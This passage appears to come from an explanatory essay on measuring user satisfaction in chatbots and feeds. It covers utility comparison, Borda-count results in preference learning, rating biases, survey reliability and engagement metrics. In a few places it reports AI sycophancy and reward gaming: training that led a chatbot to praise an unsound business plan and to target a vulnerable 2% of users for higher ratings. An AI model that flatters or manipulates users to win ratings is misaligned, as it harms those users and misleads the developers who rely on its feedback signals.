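Adding up scores assumes that a point means the same for everyone. People use rating scales differently, which the next section covers, but there would be a problem even if they didn't. Suppose Ann and Ben share an assistant that can be either brief or chatty. Ann scores brief 4 and chatty 2, while Ben scores brief 1 and chatty 2, so brief wins by 5 to 4. If Ben's scores were three times as high, at 3 and 6, chatty would win by 8 to 7. Ben would choose chatty in both cases, so his choice between the two styles cannot show which set of numbers is right.

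Economists call such numbers utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026) report in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that economists broadly agree that comparing utilities between people requires a value judgement from outside the data. Caradonna and Raines look for a basis for comparison in a shared unit. In their simplest case, t extra units of some good always raise everyone's utility by exactly t, so any other improvement can be measured in units of that good. For Ann and Ben, the good might be time. If an extra minute is worth the same to both of them, however many they already have, developers could ask how many minutes each would give up to get the style they prefer.

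Someone still has to use judgement to choose a unit, because several may qualify and different units can rank the same options differently. Caradonna and Raines also do not claim that the resulting numbers show how satisfied anyone really feels. They find little justification for comparing people by what they would pay, although money is the obvious candidate for a unit. A rich user might pay $50 to get rid of a mild annoyance, while a poor user could not pay $50 to avoid a serious harm.

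Refusing to compare people's satisfaction at all would be worse, because a developer could then approve only changes that leave nobody less satisfied, and almost any update to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will displease someone. Most people are also confident about comparisons in extreme cases. The woman with the unsound business plan loses more when she loses her savings than another user does when a reply is a little too long.

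### Sums, averages and the worst off

Suppose a hundred people use an app. Eighty rate it 4 and twenty rate it 1, so the average is 3.4. If the developer makes the app so irritating for the twenty that they leave, and the other eighty keep rating it 4, the average rises to 4.0 even though nobody is more satisfied.

Whether maximising the total removes this temptation depends on which rating counts as zero. With the ratings as given, losing the twenty cuts the total from 340 to 320, so the developer has no reason to want them gone. But if a rating of 3 means that the app makes no difference, the scores become +1 and −2, and the total rises from 40 to 80 when the twenty leave. That could be the right result if the app was making them worse off, but star ratings don't show which score means "no difference". A developer who tried to protect the least satisfied user would have the same temptation,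 because the lowest score among current users rises from 1 to 4 when the twenty leave. The remedy is to fix the group in advance and keep counting people after they leave, at whatever level of satisfaction they then have.

A system can drive people away without anyone intending it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines systems, such as speech recognisers, that are trained to minimise average error. Minority groups, such as non-native speakers, contribute little to the average, so they tend to get worse service. Some of them leave, and the smaller group then counts for even less in the next round of training. The paper shows that this can make an initially fair system unfair. It proposes minimising the worst error over all populations close to the observed one, which protects minorities without engineers having to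 know who belongs to them. In a test on text autocomplete, this method improved satisfaction among minority users.

Each way of combining scores has something to be said for it:

- **Sums** count a gain of one unit equally whoever receives it, so a large benefit to a few can outweigh a slight one to many. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) appeals to a theorem that derives addition from widely accepted axioms, but notes that the theorem concerns gambles, not definite outcomes such as a particular answer. The drawback is that a total can grow just by adding users. A thousand people at 1 outscore two hundred at 4.
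- **Averages** avoid that problem and allow fair comparisons between a large service and a small one. The economist John Harsanyi also argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the highest average. For a fixed group of people, the average and the sum always agree.
- **Protecting the worst off**, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, prevents many small gains from outweighing one person's ruin. Taken strictly, though, it would reduce ninety-nine users from 5 to 2 in order to raise one from 1 to 1.1.

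One compromise is to multiply people's scores instead of adding them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are the same, but multiplying the scores of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. Multiplication favours the more equal result but allows a large enough gain for some people to outweigh a loss for others.

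None of these rules can correct scores that are wrong. Suppose a hundred users all rate a chatbot 4. A change to the chatbot then harms two of them, perhaps by encouraging a delusion, but those two raise their ratings to 5 and the other ninety-eight ratings stay the same. The average rises to 4.02, the total and the product of the scores also rise, and the lowest score is still 4. If the scores measured benefit and the two had fallen from 4 to 1, the average would drop to 3.94, and anyone protecting the worst off would reject the change. A later section describes training that produced a chatbot which targeted a vulnerable 2% of users.

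### Weak preferences, strong preferences and the Borda count

If 60 users prefer answer A to answer B by one unit of satisfaction and 40 prefer B to A by ten, A wins a vote 60 to 40. But B produces more total satisfaction, because giving everyone A instead of B adds 60 units for the first group and takes away 400 from the second. The case for B depends on comparing how strongly different people feel. If developers score each person's worse answer 0 and better answer 1, which is one of the units Caradonna and Raines discuss, every preference has the same strength and A wins again.

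Chatbot developers mostly collect comparisons, which show which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Even if people always choose the answer they prefer, training can make the chatbot give A more often than the share of people who prefer it, as happened with praise of the business plan. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, a chatbot that initially gave each answer half the time would give A 98% of the time after training, so the forty people with strong preferences would almost never get the answer they want.

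*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The omission is a small convenience for most students but a serious loss for the few who can't otherwise see how to afford college. A student's income is an example of hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects people's feedback but is not among the preference model's inputs.

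They proved that training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, after the voting rule named for the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. For a set of n possible answers, the Borda count of answer a is

BC(a) = (1/n)·Σ_b p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen person, in whatever context they happen to be, prefers a to b. It is, in other words, how often a wins against the other answers on average. The theorem holds that the learned reward of a is higher than that of b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b). It assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a preference model that is free to give each answer any score, subject to a small penalty on large ones. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

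The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose C is a clumsier version of B, so that sixty people rank the answers A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. B then wins the Borda count, even though most people prefer A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
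| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B has the highest Borda count. B wins because everyone prefers it to C, not because its forty supporters feel strongly about it. If C had been a clumsier version of A, A would have won with an average of 80% to B's 40%. This matters for chatbots because they produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of copies in the data can change what the preference model learns. The rule also rewards lying. If the sixty people who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

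Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every answer, with mild conditions on that distribution's shape. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet the same-distribution condition, because people differ far more about the grants than about most other topics. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

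That proof assumes that people never choose the answer they like less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes instead that choices are noisy, and that someone who prefers an answer by a gap d picks it with probability σ(ηd). Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and η measures how reliable choices are. With η at 1, the sixty people who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the other forty almost always pick B, so A wins only about 44% of comparisons. For A to keep its majority, the sixty would have to pick it more than five times out of six. Noisy choices therefore reveal something about how strongly people prefer an answer, but not much, because people who prefer B by ten units and people who prefer it by a hundred would both pick it nearly every time.

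Gölz and colleagues worked out how much satisfaction this can cost. They put every user's utility between 0 and 1 and divided the best achievable average by the average that a training method achieves. If each user makes one comparison, then for every method there is some population on which this ratio is at least

(η/2)·(1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 2.5 when η is 5. In that worst case, users get about 40% of the satisfaction they could have had. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a chatbot that no rival would beat in users' comparisons, does as well as this limit allows. The standard method can do about twice as badly when η is large, and much worse still when a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting model. These are guarantees about the worst population, so a typical one may lose far less.

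The theorem about the Borda count also describes an idealised preference model. A real one calculates every score from shared features of the answers, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts that simple models of this kind can give b a higher reward than a when everyone prefers a, even after optimal training. Training settings can also change the voting rule, though few of the developers who choose these settings probably think of themselves as choosing one. Developers often record only the majority's choice for each pair, and Halpern and colleagues note that the model then ranks answers by how many of these contests they win. In the table, that would put A first again.

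### Different answers for different people

Much of the conflict between A and B comes from giving everyone the same answer. If the chatbot could tell the two groups apart, it could give A to the sixty and B to the forty, which is worth 460 units more than giving each group the answer it likes less. Researchers call methods that try to respect such differences pluralistic alignment. Some train a separate reward for each group or user, and others give priority to the worst-served group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes one method of the second kind, MaxMin-RLHF.

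Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that extends the best possible worst-case guarantee to every group on a predefined list, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on only one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees was 1.28 times as satisfying as what Nash learning provided, but only 1.08 times as satisfying as what the new method provided.

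The new method needs to know which groups a user belongs to. The college-admissions chatbot, for example, would have to know, or ask, whether a student's family could afford the fees. Brodkey and colleagues showed that no method can improve on the old guarantee if the available information about users does not help predict their preferences. The chatbot could also ask each person more questions. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, but that two can be enough, under some conditions, to identify the mix of preferences.

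Separate answers work less well when people have to share the result. A school may need one policy on homework help for the whole class, and a family has to live with whatever the woman decides about her business plan. Halpern and colleagues also warn that tailoring answers to each user can reinforce the user's existing views. Some apparent disagreement may not reflect differences between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes cases in which people want different things from cases in which they have no settled preference. If the sixty and the forty would swap sides when asked again tomorrow, they are not two groups with different preferences.

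## Measuring satisfaction by asking users

Developers can ask users whether they are satisfied, but how useful the answers are depends on what developers ask, who replies and how people choose an answer.

### Buttons, stars and surveys

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A click gives no reason, so ChatGPT has followed clicks with a text box and, later, a list of possible complaints. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs but only 29% had written a comment. Users also could not change their feedback later, so the woman with the business plan could not have withdrawn a thumbs-up after losing her savings.

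Star ratings show how good people think something was, though each user decides what four stars means. OpenHands, an AI agent that writes and runs software, shows users a prompt to rate its work out of five whenever it finishes a piece of work. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) report in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* that users rate only about 5% of interactions and give 4.07 stars on average.

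In a side-by-side comparison, a user sees two answers and picks the one they prefer. ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to do this, and public leaderboards rank chatbots by such votes. This method doesn't require people to agree on what a four-star rating means, but the answer they pick may still be bad.

Item surveys ask about a single post or video. Facebook, for example, has asked "Is this post worth your time?" The platform usually chooses the users and items at random, so the heaviest users don't dominate the results as they do with buttons. Surveys can also clarify what a click meant. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who clicks "like" on a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. That person may like the awards, the artist or her dress. But platforms can ask about only a tiny fraction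 of what people see, so they have to predict the answers for the rest.

Platforms also survey people about a service as a whole. YouTube has asked viewers whether their homepage had too many clickbait videos that day, or too few from new channels. Such questions can reveal problems that no single video causes, but the answers don't show which videos to change.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, as long as the thing it measures hasn't changed. It has construct validity if it really measures the concept that people use it to measure. The difference is easier to see if a user's rating x is split into three parts:

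x = s + b + e

Here s is her actual satisfaction and e is random error, such as a slip of the finger, which would be different if she rated the same answer again. The remaining part, b, is error that would be the same every time, such as a habit of being polite. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that does not come from e:

reliability = Var(s + b) / Var(x)

A measure can therefore be perfectly reliable and still be wrong, because b counts towards reliability just as s does. If the woman with the business plan would give the praise five stars every time, her rating is reliable. It is also a valid measure of judged satisfaction at the end of the chat, but it is not a valid measure of benefit at all.

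Researchers can test reliability by asking the same people again, and validity by checking ratings against other evidence. For the coding agent OpenHands, ratings were slightly higher when the agent saved its code changes or sent them to a shared project, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.12 (0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect match). Chen and colleagues also read 20 low-rated sessions and found concrete failures, such as repeated test errors. Low ratings for a coding agent therefore seem to reflect real problems, perhaps because programmers can see when code doesn't run.

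*Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) used an AI interviewer to ask people about their experience with chatbots. People were much more lenient when they gave explicit ratings than when they answered the interviewer in words, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the answers. Either the ratings or the answers are a poor measure of satisfaction, or the two measure different things.

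### What platforms have learned from surveys

Platforms publish little about their surveys. The best public record is a paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which combines public evidence, including leaked Facebook documents, with what 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions said at a one-day workshop. Outsiders can't check what the participants said, and some of the figures come from a single platform.

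Several participants said it is hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so the question barely separates somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

The wording of a question also affects the results. Participants often got different results when they asked users whether a post made them angry and when they asked whether it would anger other people. Results also differed between asking whether people like a post and asking whether it is good for the world. None of these wordings is the correct one, because they ask about different things. But a platform can also choose a question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good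 for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to find misinformation, but it doesn't show that the question measures satisfaction.

Five of the seven platforms used item surveys. Like YouTube, several platforms predict the answers they don't collect. One said its predictions usually had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the predictions will correctly rank two posts about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Several platforms added that the same model's accuracy could differ between kinds of content, such as cats and politics.

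People's answers to surveys about a whole service hardly change when its ranking does. In 2018 Facebook made a large change to its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, but this increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Across the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, ranking changes typically shifted broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. If people's ratings of their lives on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a tenth of a point.

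Questions about specific experiences work better than questions about general well-being. One participating platform said that "a narrow scope works", because a platform can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers but would find it quite difficult to raise teenagers' general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of unfavourable comparison with other people fell by 2% but well-being stayed the same.

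Ranking may still affect well-being. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a 1% change on average could be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. Experiments on individual users also don't measure the effect of publishers changing what they produce to suit a new ranking.

### What happens when the survey barely moves

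An insensitive survey gives an optimiser little information. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups takes about 16/d² answers from each group. That is 6,400 answers for a difference of 0.05 and 160,000 for a difference of 0.01. If only one user in a hundred answers, the platform has to ask 16 million people in each group to detect the smaller difference.

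Suppose a team tests twenty changes to a feed, each of which raises clicks by 1% and lowers satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations. The team can easily detect the rise in clicks but not the fall in satisfaction, so it approves all twenty. If the effects add up, satisfaction has fallen by 0.2 standard deviations, although no single test detected the drop. An automated optimiser would do the same thing faster. Giving the satisfaction survey more weight in the optimiser's formula wouldn't help much, because that multiplies the noise along with the signal.

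A better remedy is to keep one group of users on the old feed throughout and compare them with everyone else at the end. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes only about 400 answers per group. Some platforms already run such long comparisons. They can show that something has gone wrong, but not which of the twenty changes caused it, and by then people have been using the worse feed for months.

### Users who don't answer

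Most users never give feedback, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 800 of them, or 80%, are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the developer receives 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44%. If those percentages are reversed, the developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 95%.

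In general, if a share q of users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at rates r₁ and r₀, the approval rate is

q·r₁ / (q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀)

Developers can't work out q from only the number of users and the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Sixteen thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down could also come from a chatbot that satisfied 160 of its 1,000 users, if 10% of the satisfied users clicked thumbs-up and 2.4% of the other 840 clicked thumbs-down. Having ten times as many users wouldn't help, because both counts would also be ten times as large.

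*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested a correction on simulated feedback, assuming that dissatisfied users are more likely to click a rating. The raw approval rate was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when given rough figures for how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Versions without good information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real product where the share of answers rated good was 34% in the feedback and 83% after correction, though that example comes from an earlier publication describing their own method.

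Their assumption may not hold for every chatbot. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, 86% of the thumbs ratings that ChatGPT users gave were thumbs-up. That could mean that most users were satisfied, that satisfied users gave ratings more often, or both.

Users who give feedback also differ from other users in ways unrelated to satisfaction. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, people who used ChatGPT every day were more likely to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and about a third of the 78 people who had given no feedback hadn't known they could. The OpenHands users who gave ratings sent more messages than those who didn't. Han and colleagues report that users of Meta's chatbot tend to leave hearts in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or their bond with the AI, and often when saying goodbye.

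An update can therefore change the approval rate just by changing who responds. Suppose a chatbot started ending its chats with a warm goodbye, and satisfied users then clicked twice as often. The 16 thumbs-up in the first example would become 32, and approval would rise from 44% to 62% without anybody being more satisfied.

Some users stay silent because they don't know what to say. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that only about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations contained written feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". Interviews with 16 regular chatbot users identified four barriers to good feedback, one of which is that people can't always verify an answer. Twenty people who tried both a redesigned interface and ordinary ChatGPT gave more and better feedback with the redesign. But the woman with the business plan could not have learned from any feedback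 form that her plan was unsound.

### People who use the scale differently

Even if everyone answered, their ratings would not be directly comparable. One person gives five stars to anything that works, while another keeps five for the best answer she has ever had. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* tested how well AI judges could predict the ratings that 90 people had given to 6,474 chatbot replies. Judges given no information about the person produced ratings that had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the real ones. Copying a rating from the same person's history reached 0.33, so knowing how someone rates was more useful than having an AI judge the reply. A judge that used both the reply and a summary of the person's past ratings reached 0.36. Most of the participants were Chinese students planning things such as trips and meals, so the exact figures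 may not apply elsewhere.

Survey researchers have long found that people in some cultures choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others, who prefer the middle. A company that compared average ratings between two countries that differ in this way might conclude that its chatbot worked better in one, even if users were equally satisfied in both.

Rating habits also affect how much each person counts. If one user rates two answers 1 and 5, and another who feels the same about them rates them 3 and 4, the first user has four times as much influence on the difference between the answers' average ratings.

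Developers can adjust each person's ratings to a common average, but this can hide real differences. Suppose a chatbot works badly in Welsh, and Welsh speakers rate it 2 while everyone else rates it 4. After the adjustment, both groups would appear equally satisfied. A low rating can come from a strict user or a bad service, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

### Guessing satisfaction from the conversation

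Since so few people give ratings, developers have tried using language models to estimate users' satisfaction from their conversations. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) tested this on about 2,100 conversations that people had rated from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". Given two conversations with different ratings, a language model that scored the transcripts picked the higher-rated one 70% of the time. A second model used only the pattern of the conversation, such as long pauses, repetition and drift away from the user's goal, and was right 68% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80%. The test left out pairs with equal ratings, and including them would make the task harder.

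Results for the coding agent were weaker. Chen and colleagues gave three language models the full record of each session, and the models' estimates correlated with users' ratings at 0.14 to 0.23. All three models rated sessions lower than the users did. A simpler statistical model that used 15 features of each session, including the tone of the user's messages, reached a correlation of 0.29.

Some of this disagreement may come from the ratings themselves. If only half of the variation in ratings is reliable, even a perfect estimate of the reliable part couldn't have a correlation above 0.71 with them. People also find it hard to judge whether users are satisfied. Gooding and Grefenstette cite a large analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which human readers barely agreed with one another about whether users seemed satisfied, and an AI classifier agreed only marginally with the readers. The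 readers had seen only the user's messages, not the chatbot's answers.

Language models can also miss what a user was unhappy about. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports a test using real complaints about chatbot answers. A model revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged which revision was better in cases where only the one made with the complaint fixed the problem. It chose that revision in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions and in 54% when a small one had. In the other cases it chose the wrong revision or called a tie.

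These figures are uncertain because another AI judge decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A test with deliberate mistakes is more trustworthy because the judge and human checkers agreed more closely (0.81). An example of such a mistake is a command that should delete only inactive accounts but is missing that condition, so it deletes every account. Gemini preferred the corrected answer in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. Newer models may well do better, but some complaints depend on what only the user knows. If developers replaced users' feedback with an AI's estimate, they could lose the complaints that an AI is least able to predict.

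### What averaging can and can't fix

Defenders of ratings can reply that a measure doesn't have to be accurate for each person to be useful overall. Random errors tend to cancel out when ratings are averaged, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. If individual ratings have a random error of one star, the average of 100 is typically off by 0.1 stars, and the average of a million by 0.001.

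Meta's experience supports this. Han and colleagues' model can't reliably predict whether a particular message will get a heart, but its average predictions over 10,000 prompts for each of ten chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. Weak predictions can also help a recommender that has many items to choose from. If predicted and actual survey answers follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.2, the video with the highest prediction out of 1,000 will on average score about 0.65 standard deviations higher than a random video.

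Developers can also combine a few real ratings with many predicted ones. Chen and colleagues start with the average real rating and adjust it by the difference between a model's average predictions for unrated and rated sessions. If the real average is 4.07 and the model predicts 3.9 for rated sessions and 3.7 for unrated ones, the full adjustment gives 3.87. This method narrowed their margins of error by about 40%, which would take nearly three times as many ratings without the predictions. In one comparison of two Claude models, real ratings alone put the difference in satisfaction between −4% and 12%, while the combined method put it between 2% and 8%.

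The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. Of the 15 features that Chen and colleagues checked, only the number of messages differed much between the two groups. But if people skip the rating for reasons that these features don't capture, the combined estimate will be wrong too, and its narrow margin of error will make it look more trustworthy than it is.

Averaging removes e from the earlier formula but leaves the average of b. It can't correct for the missing opinions of people who never respond, a question that measures the wrong thing, or a mistake that most users make. Some of these errors cancel when developers compare two versions. If users are always half a star too generous, both versions gain half a star and the better one still wins. But an error doesn't cancel when one version causes more of it, for example by flattering users more. Han and colleagues say that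 their model mainly captures positive tone, so its correlation of 0.95 shows that it predicts hearts well, not that it measures how much the chatbot helps people. With a million ratings from people with unsound business plans, developers would know the two-star gap between praise and criticism to within a few thousandths of a star, but the gap would still favour praise.

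## Inferring satisfaction from what users do

Few people answer surveys, but everyone who uses a platform leaves a record of what they did. Developers can try to infer satisfaction from engagement, such as clicks, watch time and replies, and from retention, meaning whether and how often people come back. Companies usually report retention as the number of people active each day or month.

### The argument from revealed preference

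The case for using these records rests on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. YouTube relied on it in 2012 when it explained why it had begun to favour videos that kept people watching. If viewers watched more, the company wrote, that was a signal that they were happier with what they had found. The argument goes like this:

1. People who choose freely choose what they want most from the options they have.
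2. Users freely choose what to watch, when to stop and whether to return.
3. So a system that gets people to watch more and return more often gives them more of what they want.

Behaviour has advantages over surveys because it covers people who never fill in a form and takes more commitment than answering a question. Watching a documentary, for example, takes an hour of someone's evening, while anyone can say that she loves them. But a choice shows what someone wants only if she has good alternatives, chooses deliberately and knows what she is choosing.

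Users can choose only from what the system offers. Someone who has only ever seen popular videos may keep picking the one that bores her least, and her clicks will make it look as if popular videos suit her. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform on which most users prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones. On each visit, users take the best item recommended to them or go elsewhere, and the platform learns their tastes from these choices. In this model, optimising for engagement can leave users much worse off, whereas starting with a mix of popular and niche items can give nearly the best results for both users and engagement.

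Many choices are not deliberate either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. The document reports that 0.72% of people turned the setting on themselves, while 35% left it on when it was the default. About a third of users apparently went along with whichever default they got, so their behaviour reveals little about whether they wanted to see like counts.

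### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube's early recommendations did not meet the third condition, that users know what they are choosing. Until 2012 YouTube ranked recommended videos by clicks, but people click before they have seen the video, so a click shows only that the title and thumbnail appealed to them. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match in 2011, who clicks on video after video and keeps finding people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each click counts as a success, though he makes each new one because the last video disappointed him. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly landed on it while channel-surfing.

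In March 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. According to Business Insider, just as many people kept visiting the site and watch time rose considerably. Watch time is a better measure than views because viewers can leave once they see what a video is, though they can also stay for reasons other than enjoyment. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building YouTube's recommender, admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

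YouTube therefore added its star survey and a measure called "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. This excludes a lot of regretted viewing, but among well-rated videos it still favours longer ones. A twenty-minute explanation counts for twice as much as an equally good ten-minute one.

YouTube now describes its goal more broadly. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports on a September 2026 interview with Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube. He said the system aims for long-term value to the user, judged by whether people return and feel that YouTube delivered. He added that no single metric is a good indicator of value, and noted that some viewers sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. The weight of each signal also varies with the person and the device.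 A YouTube employee conducted the interview, and the company published no data with it, so outsiders can't tell how closely the ranking follows this description.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Goodrow's late nights are an example of a problem that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modelled mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it, although the guest hoped someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it. The model assumes the platform wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them, not from greed.

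A user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and she sees one item after another:

- While the reflective self still wants more, each item is worth v to her on average. The time it takes would have been worth W if she had spent it elsewhere.
- After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Otherwise she is done, and further items are worth nothing to her.
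- After each item, the impulsive self reaches for the next one with probability p, whether or not the reflective self is done. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self is done, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second phase she stays only because the impulsive self keeps reaching for more. That lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

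expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self can predict all this before she opens the app, and she stays away if her expected utility is negative. Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.5:

| Content | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 items | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 items | 1 |
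| As moreish as she will accept | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 items | 0 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | about 0.929 | 14 items | 7 |

If the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions grow from 10 items to 14 while her utility falls from 5 to 1. If it offers content that holds her reflective interest for longer, sessions also grow to 14 items, but her utility rises to 7. A platform that measures only session length would see the same improvement in both cases.

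The platform would also get no warning before she left. As p rises, her sessions keep getting longer until p reaches 5/6, and beyond that she quits. When a platform can change only moreishness, sessions are always longest at the setting where the user gets nothing out of them. This could explain why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of each item is 1.5 + p, with q still at 0.9. As p increases, utility rises from 5 to a peak of about 9.7 when p is 0.68, then falls to 0 when p is about 0.93. Up to the peak, longer sessions mean a happier user.

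Engagement is also a good guide when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues give an upper limit on the user's loss in that case. If p is never above 0.05, values stay within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best possible feed leads to sessions of ten items, then choosing the feed with the longest sessions lowers her utility by at most about 0.5, or roughly a tenth.

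A platform could find out which situation it is in by asking people how long they wanted to stay. The user of the moreish feed wanted 10 items and saw 14, and the gap of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so the platform can calculate p. It could also suggest a break. People who still want more will carry on, while many of those who were only hooked will leave. But the platform should not just minimise unwanted viewing, because driving everyone away would eliminate it.

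One objection is that the model sides with the reflective self by definition. It treats items in the second phase as worth nothing to her however much she enjoys them, so a hedonist would want to know how those items feel. People may also describe their tastes as more serious than they are. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When the participants designed a feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. This suggests that their stated values were sincere, but they were choosing for somebody else. The researchers also selected people who showed this gap, so the study can't show how common it is.

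### When a short session is a success

Session length can mislead even when the user has no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions is worse for the user than some alternative, then either it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds the user's reflective interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

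Suppose p is 0 and W is 1. A clear set of videos is worth 3 per item and answers her question after two items on average, so her utility is (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. A rambling series is worth 1.3 per item and takes ten items, so her utility is 0.3 × 10 = 3. She is slightly worse off with the rambling series, but her sessions are five times as long.

Chatbots are especially prone to this problem because people often bring them a task. Someone who asks how to reset a router might leave after one answer because it worked, or because it was useless and she gave up, and the message log would look the same. A long chat is just as ambiguous, since she might be absorbed in writing a story or repeatedly correcting the same mistake.

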